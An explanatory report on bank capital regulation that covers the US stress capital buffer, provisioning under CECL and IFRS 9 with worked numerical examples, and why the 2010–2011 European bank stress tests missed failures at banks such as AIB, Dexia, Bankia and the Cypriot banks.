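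The older regime counted all the payouts a bank planned to make during the recession, while the buffer counts only one year of dividends and no buybacks. Suppose a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets plans to spend $0.5 billion on dividends and $1 billion on buybacks each year, and its CET1 ratio falls by 3 percentage points in the test. Under the old regime, it needed a starting ratio of about 10.5% to carry out its plan, made up of the 4.5% minimum, 3% for losses and 3% for two years of payouts. Under the new one, it needs 8%, because the 3% for payouts shrinks to 0.5% for one year of dividends.

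Banks had argued that they would never keep buying back shares in a deep recession, because the capital rule would stop them. Tarullo accepts this argument. The older assumption that payouts would continue came from the crisis of 2007–2009, when many large banks kept paying dividends as their losses grew, but the rule's automatic limits did not exist then.

But the new regime also raised the requirement for the largest banks by adding their surcharge, which the old test had left out. With a surcharge of 3%, the bank in the example would need 11%, slightly more than before. In a memo reproduced by the Financial Services Forum (2025), a trade group for the largest US banks, Federal Reserve staff estimated that CET1 requirements would stay about the same on average, rising for the largest banks and falling for the others.

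### Frozen until 2027

Ally's actual buffer in June 2026 was also 2.6%, but it came from the 2024 test. The 2026 results did not change any bank's requirement, because the Federal Reserve's board had voted in February to keep existing buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that had been open to public comment (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Barr voted against the freeze because it kept buffers at outdated levels, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. For some banks, the outdated level is probably too high. The US arm of Barclays still has a buffer of 4.4%, although its CET1 ratio fell by only 2.5 points in the 2026 test. The formula would produce 4.4% only if the bank planned nearly $2 billion of dividends.

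### Averaging two years of results

Banks also object to how much their requirements change from year to year. A bank's buffer can rise even when it has taken no more risk, because the Federal Reserve has changed the scenario or a model. The bank may then have to sell shares at a bad time or cut lending. From 2028, the Federal Reserve will therefore average the projected falls in a bank's capital ratio from its two most recent tests. It will then add the current year's planned dividends and apply the 2.5% floor.

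The table shows the effect on two invented banks, leaving out dividends. The first bank's risk is stable, but its results vary with the scenario. The second bank is becoming riskier.

| Year | Stable bank: latest fall | Stable bank: two-year average | Riskier bank: latest fall | Riskier bank: two-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | – | 3.0 | – |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
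| 4 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

From year 2 onwards, the stable bank's results change by an average of 1.25 points a year, while the two-year average changes by half as much. Averaging typically has this effect when results vary at random. But the riskier bank's buffer is half a point too low in years 3, 4 and 5, and catches up only when the bank's risk stops rising. If the bank had $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, its buffer would be $500 million too small in each of those years.

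The Federal Reserve expects its changes to the test to reduce yearly swings in requirements by about 50%. Averaging alone may do much less. In the Federal Reserve staff memo *Proposed rule to reduce the volatility of the stress capital buffer requirement*, Gibson, Lindo and colleagues (2025) applied averaging to results from 2019 to 2024. The average yearly change in the buffer fell by 17%, from 0.65 percentage points to 0.54. For the largest US banks, it fell by 44%. One reason for the difference is that averaging does not apply to banks that take the test only every other year, as Ally usually does.

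The main objection to averaging is the delay. The Levy Economics Institute points out that projected falls have been shrinking since 2024, so averaging would currently make requirements slightly stricter. If risks start to grow, it will make them looser. Adriana Kugler, then a Federal Reserve governor, worried that the requirements would rest on data averaging 18 months old, according to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*. The test uses figures from the end of the previous year, and under the proposal a new buffer would take effect in the January after the test. By then the newer figures would be a year old and the older ones two years old.

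The Federal Reserve asked for comments on averaging only when a bank's result got worse, which would phase in buffer increases but apply decreases at once. A regulator worried about delay could instead average only when the result improved. The riskier bank's buffer would then rise as soon as its result got worse, but the stable bank's buffer would also be higher on average, even though its risk had not changed.

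Feldberg and Metrick argue that banks and regulators would disagree about how fast a requirement should rise even if they agreed on every model, because their interests conflict. A bank that cuts its dividend or sells shares alarms its investors and suffers the consequences itself, while much of the benefit of a safer bank goes to other people. Feldberg and Metrick think regulators should make the final decision but should be wary of forcing rapid changes outside a crisis.

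### Supervisors' judgment in the UK and the euro area

In Britain and the euro area, no formula converts a bank's result directly into its requirement. The Bank of England's supervisors consider the result when they set each bank's individual buffer, which they keep confidential. The Bank also uses the combined results to help set the countercyclical capital buffer, which applies to all banks' UK lending. It can cut this buffer in a downturn so that banks have more room to lend.

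The European Central Bank uses the results to set Pillar 2 guidance, the CET1 it expects a bank to hold above its binding requirements. It first groups banks by how far their capital falls in the adverse scenario. Supervisors then choose a figure for each bank, using what else they know about it. A bank that drops below its guidance does not face automatic limits on dividends, but the central bank may intervene.

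This approach lets supervisors correct for a bad model. If they think a projection exaggerates a bank's running costs, for example, they can ask for less capital than the result implies. But outsiders can't easily tell whether supervisors treated two banks with similar results alike or were lenient with one of them. The US formula makes such leniency much harder to hide.

### Separating the test from the requirement

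Barr now thinks that the 2020 reform turned too much of the test into regulation and left the Federal Reserve less able to allow for what is unusual about each bank. The reform also gave banks grounds to argue in court that the models and scenarios should be open to public comment, because the test sets a binding requirement. Barr proposes setting buffers by a fixed rule, which would remove the Federal Reserve's legal reason to publish the models and scenarios.

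The difficulty is setting the fixed requirements. Barr suggests 2.5% would probably suit most banks outside the largest group. Among the largest, those with big trading operations would need more, perhaps through a charge linked to the risks in their trading books. Morgan Stanley, for example, had a buffer of 4.3% in June 2026. If later test results showed the requirements were too high or too low, the Federal Reserve could revise them.

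The June 2026 figures suggest that a fixed buffer of 2.5% would be a cut for more banks than Barr implies. Of the 25 banks outside the largest group, 16 had a higher buffer, including Capital One at 4.5%. The individual requirements that Barr would allow in exceptional cases could cover an outlier like the US arm of Deutsche Bank. But to keep capital at its current level, the Federal Reserve would need either many such exceptions or a higher fixed buffer that would also apply to banks whose results don't justify it.

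Tarullo would ideally keep the link between test results and capital requirements and have the Federal Reserve use several scenarios and update its models often. But he doubts this would last, because banks lobby for predictable requirements and government agencies tend to settle into routines. New leadership could also loosen or tighten the test whenever control of the White House changed. He therefore leans "quite reluctantly" towards separating the test from capital requirements rather than keeping the present system with its flaws.

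Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, reportedly calls the stress test an increasingly hollow exercise and wants supervisors to use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions rather than to set capital requirements.

There are two good arguments for keeping the link. One is that the formula can require more capital from the banks that would lose most in a crisis, while a fixed rule would have to require more from every bank to get the same protection against losses at the riskiest ones. The 2.5% floor limits this benefit, but buffers still range from 2.5% to 11.5%. Feldberg and Metrick supported the stress capital buffer for a similar reason, as a way to combine fixed minimums with requirements that respond to each bank's risks.

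Tarullo also expects that senior people at both the banks and the Federal Reserve would take the test less seriously if it did not affect capital. A bank that expects a bad result to limit its dividends has a strong reason to find out why it did badly. Without that threat, a bad result would have no automatic consequence, and supervisors would have to follow up themselves.

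## Stress capital compared with expected-loss provisions under CECL and IFRS 9

Provisions cover some of a bank's loan losses, and reduce its capital, before any stress test begins. They are based on the average loss across possible futures, whereas a stress test estimates the losses in one bad future.

### The incurred-loss rule

For decades, banks could make provisions only for losses that had already happened. A 2009 report by the FSB, an international group of financial authorities, dates the US version of this rule to 1975 and the international version to 2003. A bank needed evidence of a loss, such as a borrower losing a job or missing payments. *Accounting for Credit Losses* explains that under the US rule, a bank recorded a loss once it had probably occurred. If a bank expected 1% of its new mortgages to default each year but every borrower was still paying, it could record little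 or nothing.

The rule had the clear advantage of limiting banks' use of provisions to manage their reported earnings, as *Expected-Loss-Based Accounting for Impairment of Financial Instruments* points out. A bank that is free to estimate future losses can overestimate them in a good year, then reverse the provision in a bad year to hide a fall in profit.

The drawback became obvious in the financial crisis. BIS's *The new era of expected credit loss provisioning* reports that many people thought banks had recognized losses "too little, too late". During the boom, banks reported the full interest on risky loans but almost none of the losses the interest was meant to pay for. The profits looked high enough to support dividends and more lending. When borrowers began to default, provisions rose sharply and used up capital at the worst time.

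ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, stresses that changing the rule does not change the total loss over a loan's life, only when the bank records it. The bank also has to expect a loss to record it earlier. A lender that in 2006 expected house prices to keep rising would have expected few defaults, so an expected-loss rule would not have made it provide for many more.

### IFRS 9's three stages

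The International Accounting Standards Board issued its replacement, IFRS 9, in July 2014, and the standard took effect in January 2018 (IASB slides). *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/2067* (2016), which adopted the standard into EU law, makes the provision depend on whether a loan has become riskier since the bank made it. Banks and regulators describe the result as three stages.

| | Condition of the loan | Provision | Bank records interest on |
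|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | No significant rise in credit risk | 12-month expected loss | The full loan |
| Stage 2 | Significant rise in credit risk | Lifetime expected loss | The full loan |
| Stage 3 | Already impaired, for example by a default | Lifetime expected loss | The loan minus the provision |

The 12-month figure includes everything the bank would lose on loans that may default in the next 12 months, even if the missing payments fall due years later.

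A loan moves to Stage 2 because its risk has risen, whatever its current level. Suppose one borrower had a 3% yearly chance of default when the bank made the loan and still does, while another started at 0.5% and is now at 2%. The second loan is safer, but it may need a lifetime provision while the first stays in Stage 1. The reasoning is that the interest rate on the first loan already reflects a 3% risk, while the rate on the second no longer covers its risk.

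Banks must look for signs of trouble before a borrower misses a payment, if they can get such information without undue cost. If a payment is more than 30 days late, banks must presume under the standard that the risk has risen significantly, unless they can show otherwise. Loans can move back to Stage 1 if they recover.

### CECL's lifetime loss from the first day

The US Financial Accounting Standards Board chose a simpler rule in June 2016. Under its current expected credit loss (CECL) standard, a bank records the expected loss over a loan's whole life when it makes the loan. ABA Banking Journal's *FASB Issues Final Loan Loss Accounting Standard* (2016) quotes bank regulators as calling it the "biggest change to bank accounting ever". Banks estimate the loss from past experience, current conditions and what the Journal of Accountancy describes as reasonable and supportable forecasts.

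Under CECL, a bank does not have to decide which loans have become significantly riskier. But it must record a loss as soon as it makes a loan, even though lending at a fair rate has not made it poorer. The interest that compensates it for the risk arrives over several years, so a fast-growing bank looks less profitable than it is. IFRS 9's 12-month provision is a compromise that makes this first charge smaller.

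The compromise leads to a larger jump in provisions later. Suppose a bank makes $100 million of four-year loans with a 1% yearly default rate and loses 40% of each loan that defaults. Soon afterward, the default rate doubles to 2%, and the bank judges this to be a significant rise.

| | Provision at 1% | Provision at 2% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFRS 9 | $0.40 million | $3.11 million | $2.71 million |
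| CECL | $1.58 million | $3.11 million | $1.53 million |

Both banks end up with the same provision, but the one using IFRS 9 takes a much bigger charge when the economy weakens.

### Why a provision is an average

IFRS 9 requires an "unbiased and probability-weighted" estimate of credit losses. Banks must not aim for the worst case or the best case. They also can't use only the most likely outcome, because the estimate must include the possibility of a loss even when no loss is most likely. Banks don't have to model every possible future, and for a large group of similar loans the average past loss may be enough. Otherwise they usually need at least two scenarios.

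Suppose the bank with $100 million of loans considers two kinds of year.

| | Probability | Defaults | Share lost on default | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 90% | 0.67% | 30% | $0.20 million |
| Severe year | 10% | 4% | 55% | $2.20 million |
| Weighted average | – | 1% | 40% | $0.40 million |

The 12-month provision is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 2.20, or $0.40 million. That is twice the $0.20 million loss in the most likely year, because the average includes a 10% chance of a much larger loss. But it is less than a fifth of the $2.20 million loss in a severe year. Adding more scenarios or a harsher downturn would improve the average, but a provision equal to the average would still not cover the loss in a downturn.

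IFRS 9 requires provisions to be unbiased, so any safety margin has to come from capital. A cautious regulator might like banks to add a margin to their provisions, but that would mislead investors, who use the accounts to judge what a bank is worth. CECL also requires banks to include unlikely losses, but a bank may use a single forecast instead of several scenarios if it accounts for the risk in some other way.

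### One portfolio under four measures

The same $100 million portfolio produces very different numbers under each approach. The figures below leave out discounting, which would reduce the later losses slightly, and assume nobody repays early.

| | Share of loans defaulting | Share lost on default | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incurred loss on the first day | None yet | – | 0 |
| 12-month expected loss | 1% | 40% | $0.40 million |
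| Four-year expected loss | 3.94% | 40% | $1.58 million |
| Loss in a two-year stress | 7.84% | 55% | $4.31 million |

The four-year default rate is a little under 4% because a loan can default only once. After four years, 0.99⁴, or 96.06%, of the loans have not defaulted. In the two-year stress, 4% of the remaining loans default each year.

The incurred loss counts damage that has already happened, so it is zero on the first day. The 12-month expected loss is IFRS 9's provision for a healthy loan, and roughly matches the loss that a year's interest should cover. The four-year figure is the provision under CECL from the start, and under IFRS 9 once a loan has weakened. It gives investors an estimate of how much of the $100 million the bank will never get back. Supervisors use the stress figure to set capital requirements.

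These figures estimate different things. If the bank expects to lose $1.58 million over four years and then loses $4.31 million in two, its provision was not necessarily wrong.

### When the same loss counts twice

A stress test should not count a loss again if the bank has already made a provision for it. Suppose two banks each have this portfolio and $8 million of equity before any provision, but one provisions for the 12-month figure and the other for the lifetime figure. Ignoring taxes and income, the test should work as follows, in millions of dollars.

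| | Bank with 12-month provision | Bank with lifetime provision |
|---|---|---|
| Equity before provisions | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Provision before the stress | 0.40 | 1.58 |
| Equity at the start | 7.60 | 6.42 |
| Further charge for stress losses | 3.91 | 2.73 |
| Equity after the stress | 3.69 | 3.69 |

The second bank starts with less equity but loses less during the test, so both banks finish with the same equity. If the supervisor instead subtracted the full $4.31 million from the second bank's $6.42 million, it would count $1.58 million of losses twice, and the bank would seem to finish with only $2.11 million.

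Provisions also rise during the stress. After two years, $92.2 million of the loans are still good. If the recession continued for a third year, the bank would lose about $2 million more on them, and it needs a provision for that loss by the end of the second year. Adding this charge to the $4.31 million isn't double counting, because it covers different borrowers.

### How the Federal Reserve and the European Banking Authority handle it

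The Federal Reserve's test does not use CECL's lifetime horizon and looks only four quarters ahead. The Federal Reserve's *Aggregation Models* (2025) traces the four-quarter figure to supervisory guidance from the days of the incurred-loss rule. In each quarter, the test charges the bank

provisions = losses in the quarter + change in the allowance + (A − B) / 9

The allowance is the total provision that the bank has built up and not yet used. The test sets it equal to the next four quarters of losses in the severely adverse scenario. At the start of the test, this amount is usually much larger than the allowance the bank actually reported, because banks do not normally expect a severe recession. The test spreads the difference evenly over nine quarters.

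Adding up the nine quarters shows that the formula does not count losses twice over the whole period. The changes in the allowance mostly cancel out, which leaves

total provisions = 13 quarters of losses − B

So the bank eventually gets full credit for the allowance it reported, but perhaps too late. Suppose the Federal Reserve projects losses of $0.5 million a quarter on each of the two portfolios above, so A is $2 million.

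| In millions of dollars | Reported allowance of 0.40 | Reported allowance of 1.58 |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions each quarter | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Total after four quarters | 2.71 | 2.19 |
| Total after nine quarters | 6.10 | 4.92 |

The bank with the larger allowance starts with $1.18 million less capital. It makes up $0.52 million of the difference after four quarters and all of it after nine. If capital reaches its low point in the fourth quarter, as it did for all banks combined in the 2026 test, that bank's capital is still about $0.66 million lower than the other bank's, so the test penalizes it for providing more in advance.

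Charging the whole difference in the first quarter would remove this penalty but make the test harder for both banks. Their provisions after four quarters would be $3.60 million and $2.42 million. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a longer smoothing period generally raises banks' lowest capital ratios. The method is therefore lenient to a typical bank overall, even though it delays the credit for existing provisions.

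The Federal Reserve considered using CECL in the test but did not propose it. The scenario has only 13 quarters, so a lifetime provision at the end of the ninth would require assumptions about the economy for many years afterward. The Fed also considers lifetime provisions more conservative in many cases, and it continues to study them. It is unclear how much of the scenario a bank should be assumed to foresee. Banks that foresaw the whole recession on the first day would take nearly all the provisions in the first quarter, while banks that adjusted their forecasts slowly would spread them out. Under the four-quarter rule, every bank looks one year ahead, so the Fed does not have to decide how much they foresee.

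The European Banking Authority follows the accounting standard more closely. Banks in its test project how many loans will move between IFRS 9's stages in each year of the scenario, and they calculate 12-month or lifetime losses for each stage. However, they treat the adverse scenario as certain, rather than averaging it with milder ones, and assume that they know its full path from the start. A loan that moves to Stage 2 in the first year therefore needs a provision for losses in the later years too. Banks also start with the provisions already in their accounts and charge only the additional amount. This method comes closer than the American one to what European banks would report, but it makes a bank's result depend on its own rules for deciding when a loan has become significantly riskier.

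### Provisions in 2020

Most large US banks adopted CECL on January 1, 2020, a few weeks before the pandemic reached the United States. Economists had warned that forward-looking provisions might jump just as a recession began. In *The Procyclicality of Expected Credit Loss Provisions* (2018), Abad and Suarez simulated a portfolio of European corporate loans and found that both CECL and IFRS 9 would reduce profits and capital more at the start of a downturn than the incurred-loss rule would.

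Provisions jumped in 2020. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation reported that the banks it insures, some of which still used the older incurred-loss rule, made provisions of $52.7 billion in the first quarter and $61.9 billion in the second, compared with $13.9 billion and $12.8 billion in the same quarters of 2019. Barclays, which uses IFRS 9, charged £4.8 billion in 2020, up from £1.9 billion in 2019.

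Most of the expected losses did not occur, because governments supported households and companies and many lenders let borrowers postpone payments. JPMorgan Chase charged $17.5 billion in provisions in 2020 but wrote off only $5.3 billion of loans, net of recoveries. In 2021 it reversed provisions, adding $9.3 billion to its pre-tax profit. Insured US banks together reversed $14.5 billion in the first quarter of that year.

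So provisions made bank profits fall further in the recession and rise faster in the recovery, as critics of the new rules had predicted. It is harder to establish whether they also made banks lend less. Research on the switch to IFRS 9 found that the new rule led banks to raise provisions and cut credit as credit conditions worsened. This effect is plausible, particularly under CECL, because a bank that makes new loans in a recession has to record their expected lifetime losses at once, which reduces its capital when it most wants to preserve it.

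US banks' lending to businesses, however, rose by about 15% in the first quarter of 2020, when their provisions had already quadrupled. This is weak evidence that CECL was harmless, because companies were drawing on credit lines that banks had promised them earlier. It is also hard to compare banks that had adopted CECL with those that had not, because the adopters were mostly the largest banks, which had different customers and had granted many of those credit lines.

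Regulators also weakened the link between provisions and capital before anyone could observe its full effect. In March 2020, US regulators let banks add back to their regulatory capital the initial cost of adopting CECL, plus 25% of any later increase in allowances. Banks could do this for two years and then had to phase it out over three. If a bank raised its allowance by $10 billion, its regulatory capital fell by only $7.5 billion before tax. In June, the EU went further and let banks add back, through 2021, all new provisions on loans that were not impaired. It phased out this relief by the end of 2024.

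The events of 2020 therefore provide strong evidence of how provisions behave, but only weak evidence of how they affect lending. They also don't show that the old rule was better. Under that rule, banks would have recorded fewer losses early in the pandemic, which would have been more accurate in hindsight. But nobody knew in March 2020 how much governments would spend. If the aid had been smaller, banks with large early provisions would have been better prepared than those still waiting for borrowers to miss payments.

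The stress capital buffer can soften the problem by absorbing the jump in provisions, but only if banks are willing to draw on it.

### What each rule can do

An expected-loss provision depends on how likely a severe year is. If the chance of a severe year in the two-scenario example rose from 10% to 50%, the 12-month provision would triple, from $0.40 million to $1.20 million. The loss in the severe scenario would still be $2.20 million, so a capital requirement based only on that scenario would not change. The provision also counts losses in ordinary years. At the original 10% chance, a second portfolio that loses $1 million in an ordinary year and the same $2.20 million in a severe one would have a provision of $1.12 million, nearly three times the first portfolio's $0.40 million, but its stress-test loss would be the same.

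The scenario requirement protects against large losses that are too unlikely to affect the average much. If the loss in the severe year doubled to $4.40 million, the provision would rise by only $0.22 million, while the scenario requirement would rise by the full $2.20 million.

Uncertainty about the chance of a severe year also affects the provision but not the scenario loss. If the true chance could be anywhere from 2% to 20%, the right provision could be anywhere from $0.24 million to $0.60 million, while the loss in the severe year would be the same.

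## The European tests of 2010 and 2011

European regulators ran two large tests in 2010 and 2011, when investors already feared that Greece would default on its government debt. Neither test included a default by any European government or assessed whether a bank could survive a run. By the spring of 2013, banks in Ireland, Belgium, Spain and Cyprus that had passed one or both tests had needed rescue.

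### Two tests with few failures

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), a group of national regulators, coordinated the 2010 test. The European Banking Authority (EBA) replaced CEBS in January 2011 and ran the 2011 test. The table draws on CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) and the EBA's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011).

| | July 2010 | July 2011 |
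|---|---|---|
| Organiser | CEBS | EBA |
| Banks with published results | 91 | 90 |
| EU GDP in the adverse scenario | 3 points below the baseline | 4 points below the baseline |
| Pass mark, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital of 6% | Core Tier 1 capital of 5% |
| Combined ratio | Fell from 10.3% to 9.2% | Fell from 8.9% to 7.7% |
| Banks that failed | 7 | 8 |
| Combined shortfall | €3.5 billion | €2.5 billion |

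The seven banks that failed the 2010 test were five Spanish savings banks, Hypo Real Estate of Germany and the Agricultural Bank of Greece. Another 20 banks passed with ratios between 6% and 7%, according to BIS's *EU bank stress tests*. In the American test of 2009, by comparison, ten of 19 banks were short of capital.

The 2011 test had a larger effect than its headline figure suggests. The EBA counted capital raised by the end of April 2011, and banks raised about €50 billion from January to April, partly to be sure of passing. Without that money, 20 banks would have been short by a combined €26.8 billion.

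### The banks that passed

| | Ratio after stress | Pass mark | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied Irish Banks (AIB) | 6.5% in 2010 | 6% | Ireland's rescue, November 2010 |
| Bank of Ireland | 7.1% in 2010 | 6% | Ireland's rescue, November 2010 |
| Dexia | 10.4% in 2011 | 5% | Break-up and rescue, October 2011 |
| BFA, the parent of Bankia | 5.4% in 2011 | 5% | Spain took control, May 2012 |
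| Marfin Popular | 5.3% in 2011 | 5% | Closed, March 2013 |
| Bank of Cyprus | 6.2% in 2011 | 5% | Seized part of large deposits to rebuild capital, March 2013 |

The Irish bank AIB's result depended heavily on money it did not yet have. Its announcement, AIB (2010), shows Tier 1 capital of €8.5 billion at the start, €0.9 billion of income over two years and €9.8 billion of losses. Those figures alone would have left its capital slightly below zero, but it reported €5.3 billion at the end. CEBS let banks count share issues and asset sales announced before July 2010, and The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland and AIB make the cut* reported that AIB passed on the basis that it would raise the €7.4 billion that the Irish regulator had already demanded. Planned sales probably also explain much of the fall in its risk-weighted assets, from €122 billion to €74 billion. AIB did sell its Polish bank,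 but it could not raise enough from private investors, and the Irish government had to put in €3.7 billion in December 2010.

Bank of Ireland passed with €933 million to spare. Both banks had lent heavily against Irish property and relied on short-term funding from abroad. From the middle of 2010, large depositors and bondholders withdrew their money as their claims fell due, even though the government had guaranteed those claims, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *The Financial Measures Programme Report* (2011). An outside review of the property loans would have revealed much of the weakness, but the test could not have revealed the run because CEBS did not directly test access to cash.

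Dexia was a Franco-Belgian bank that lent mainly to local governments. It reported in *Résultat du stress test 2011 à l'échelon de l'Union européenne* (2011) that its stressed capital was €7.9 billion above the pass mark. FIRSTonline's *Dexia e le bugie degli stress test* counted only eight banks with a higher capital ratio. Less than three months after the results, Belgium agreed to buy Dexia's Belgian bank for €4 billion.

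The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 28 December 2012 on State aid SA.33760* (2014) describes how Dexia ran out of funding. It had used derivatives to protect itself against rising interest rates. When rates fell sharply in the summer of 2011, it had to hand over at least €5 billion more in collateral. Its earlier government-guaranteed bonds were falling due, and the assets it borrowed against were losing value. Dexia then announced a loss of almost €4 billion for the second quarter, mostly on assets it had decided to sell. In early October, a rating downgrade led customers to withdraw several hundred million euros in a week.

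The test's adverse scenario was very different from these events. Interest rates rose in it, and Dexia's projected loss over the full two years was €1.6 billion. The test included higher funding costs but assumed that banks could still get funding. Dexia's capital ratio also made the bank look stronger than it was. Its core capital of €17 billion was 12.1% of risk-weighted assets but only 3.1% of total assets, because loans to governments have low risk weights.

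A liquidity test might well have caught the problem. An independent trustee monitoring Dexia for the European Commission reported in April 2011, eleven weeks before the stress test results, that the bank's stable funding was below the level it had promised.

Seven Spanish savings banks merged to form BFA, which put most of its business into a new bank, Bankia. Five days after the 2011 stress test results, Bankia sold €3.1 billion of shares, many of them to its own customers. The following May, it restated its 2011 profit of about €300 million as a loss of about €3 billion, and BFA asked the government for €19 billion. The main cause was bad property loans that the group had not recognised.

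Spain then hired the consultancy Oliver Wyman to estimate losses at 14 banking groups. In September 2012 the firm estimated BFA-Bankia's capital shortfall in an adverse scenario at nearly €25 billion. The EBA's method could have produced a similar figure only if someone had first corrected the bank's data, because a model will underestimate the loss on a doubtful loan to a property developer in almost any scenario if the loan is recorded as sound.

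The two large Cypriot banks held €5.9 billion of Greek government debt, about 6% of the total held by banks in the 2011 sample. They lost more than €4 billion when Greece restructured its debt in March 2012. They also had bad loans in Greece and at home, and Cyprus was too small to rescue them alone. In March 2013 the country closed Marfin Popular, by then called Laiki, and Bank of Cyprus converted 47.5% of its deposits above €100,000 into shares. Unlike Bankia's bad loans, the bond losses were easy to calculate from data the EBA had already collected.

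### How the tests treated government bonds

A bank can hold a government bond in its trading book, where it records changes in the market price, or in its banking book, where it usually keeps the bond until repayment. The 2010 test wrote down bonds only in the trading book, by 23.1% for Greece, 12.8% for Ireland and 4.7% for Germany. Most bonds were in the banking book, and the Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011) points out that the test did not stress those.

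This choice could decide whether a bank passed. AIB held €4.1 billion of Irish government debt, all of it in the banking book. A write-down of 12.8% would have cost about €530 million, and AIB passed by only €352 million.

In 2011, the EBA required banks to make provisions for banking-book bonds too. It set the minimum from the country's credit rating. For the lowest rating short of default, the calculation was

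provision = 36.15% chance of default × 40% loss in a default = 14.5%

Suppose a bank held €10 billion of Greek bonds that it planned to keep until maturity. In the 2010 test it would have taken no write-down on them, and in the 2011 test it would have needed a provision of about €1.45 billion. In the restructuring of March 2012, private creditors gave up 53.5% of the face value of their bonds, which for this bank would have been €5.35 billion. Because the new bonds they received traded at low prices, the bank's loss in market value would have been closer to €7.5 billion.

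The 14.5% is an expected loss, but a stress test should assume that the bad event happens. Even with the EBA's own loss rate, a Greek default would have cost this bank €4 billion.

The EBA said its approach was in line with the EU's commitment to prevent any member state from defaulting. An EU body would have found it hard to publish a scenario in which one did default, since investors might have taken it as a forecast. But six days after the results came out, euro-area leaders backed a plan under which private holders of Greek bonds would take losses.

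A Greek default would have caused most banks only modest direct losses, although critics concentrated on Greece. Greek and Cypriot banks held 73% of the Greek government debt in the sample. The other banks held about €27 billion, and losing half of it would have cost them roughly 1.3% of the sample's €1 trillion of core capital. Investors also worried about the much larger debts of Italy and Spain, and did not know which banks others would refuse to fund. The EBA's report acknowledged that such indirect effects might matter more than the direct ones.

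### Mild scenarios, home supervisors and weak capital

In the 2010 adverse scenario, EU GDP was flat in the first year and fell by 0.4% in the second. Actual EU GDP had fallen by 4.2% in 2009. In the scenario, Ireland's economy shrank by 2.1% and then grew by 1%. Greece's shrank by 4.6% and then by 4.3%, less than it actually did in those two years.

The projected loss rates were also low. Over two years, banks were projected to lose an average of 4.4% on loans to companies and 2.1% on loans to households and small businesses. In 2009, US regulators had projected losses of 9.1% across all loans. The loans were not the same, and American mortgages were in especially bad shape, but the gap is large. A harsher scenario would have failed more banks, including several that had barely passed, but not necessarily Dexia, which had more than twice the capital it needed to pass.

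National supervisors were responsible for running the 2010 test and checking their own banks' figures. A supervisor that found a large capital shortfall would have had to ask its own government to cover it, and some of those governments could barely borrow. In 2011 the EBA added a central review with experts from other countries. The review made banks resubmit their results, sometimes with large changes. For example, it stopped banks from projecting that their interest income would rise in the adverse scenario. But the EBA still relied on national authorities and the banks to judge the quality of loans, and the Spanish figures on loan quality were wrong.

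Definitions of capital also varied. In 2010, Tier 1 could include hybrid instruments, which are part debt and part equity and had often failed to absorb losses in the crisis. The 2011 test excluded most of them, so reported Tier 1 was 17% higher than core capital. Helaba, a German public-sector bank, refused to publish its result because the EBA would not count one of the bank's instruments, so the sample has 90 banks instead of 91.

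Even the stricter definition had weaknesses. About 10% of core capital consisted of deferred tax assets, which are mostly tax savings that a bank can use only if it later makes a profit. Countries' rules also differed on whether losses on available-for-sale bonds reduced capital.

### Funding runs and the missing backstop

Funding runs and weak governments were harder problems than the choice of scenario. In the United States, the Treasury had promised to cover any shortfall the 2009 test revealed. Europe had no common fund for this, so each country had to support its own banks. Investors who doubted a government therefore also doubted its banks, and the prospect of a bank rescue made the government's debt look riskier. Ireland's guarantee failed to keep funding in place because investors doubted that the state could honour it.

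The lack of a backstop also affected what regulators could safely publish. If the Irish regulator had announced in July 2010 that AIB needed another €10 billion, it could have started the run that came a few months later. Every government therefore had a reason to prefer a small shortfall, though that does not excuse a misleading result.

### Could investors run their own tests?

After Dexia's collapse, the Commission argued that the test was not at fault, because conditions had changed since July and the organisers had been fully open about banks' holdings of government debt (Agence Europe, *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia*, 2011). The EBA had published more than 3,000 figures for each bank, and said it wanted investors to be able to calculate results under other assumptions.

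For government bonds this is a good reply. An investor who disagreed with the scenario could take the Cypriot banks' €5.9 billion of Greek debt, assume a 50% loss and get nearly €3 billion, instead of the €0.9 billion implied by the EBA's provision.

The data were much less useful for the other failures. The published tables did not show how much collateral Dexia would owe if interest rates fell, and they showed Bankia's property loans only as the bank had classified them. An investor who found a weak bank could not order it to raise capital. The obvious response was to sell its bonds or stop lending to it, which would bring the failure closer. City A.M.'s *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt* reported that Andrea Enria, the EBA's chair, conceded in October 2011 that the test had not reassured markets, especially because of how it treated government debt.

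### Ireland's second attempt

Ireland had already run a more convincing test. As part of the country's rescue by the EU and the International Monetary Fund, its central bank hired BlackRock Solutions, an American firm, to estimate the four main banks' losses from their loan records. The central bank published the results in March 2011.

| Four banks combined, through 2013 | € billion |
|---|---|
| Core capital at the end of 2010 | 13.3 |
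| Existing provisions | +9.9 |
| Operating profit under stress | +3.9 |
| Capital increases already completed | +3.5 |
| Loan losses under stress | −27.7 |
| Losses on selling assets | −13.2 |
| Capital left | −10.3 |
| Capital needed for a 6% ratio | 8.4 |
| Shortfall | 18.7 |
| Extra buffer | 5.3 |
| Total to raise | 24.0 |

AIB needed €13.3 billion of the total and Bank of Ireland €5.2 billion. The Central Bank of Ireland projected that AIB would lose 26% on its commercial property loans over three years. In the 2010 test, AIB had projected two-year losses of about 6% on all its loans to companies. The periods and loan types differ, but not by enough to explain the gap.

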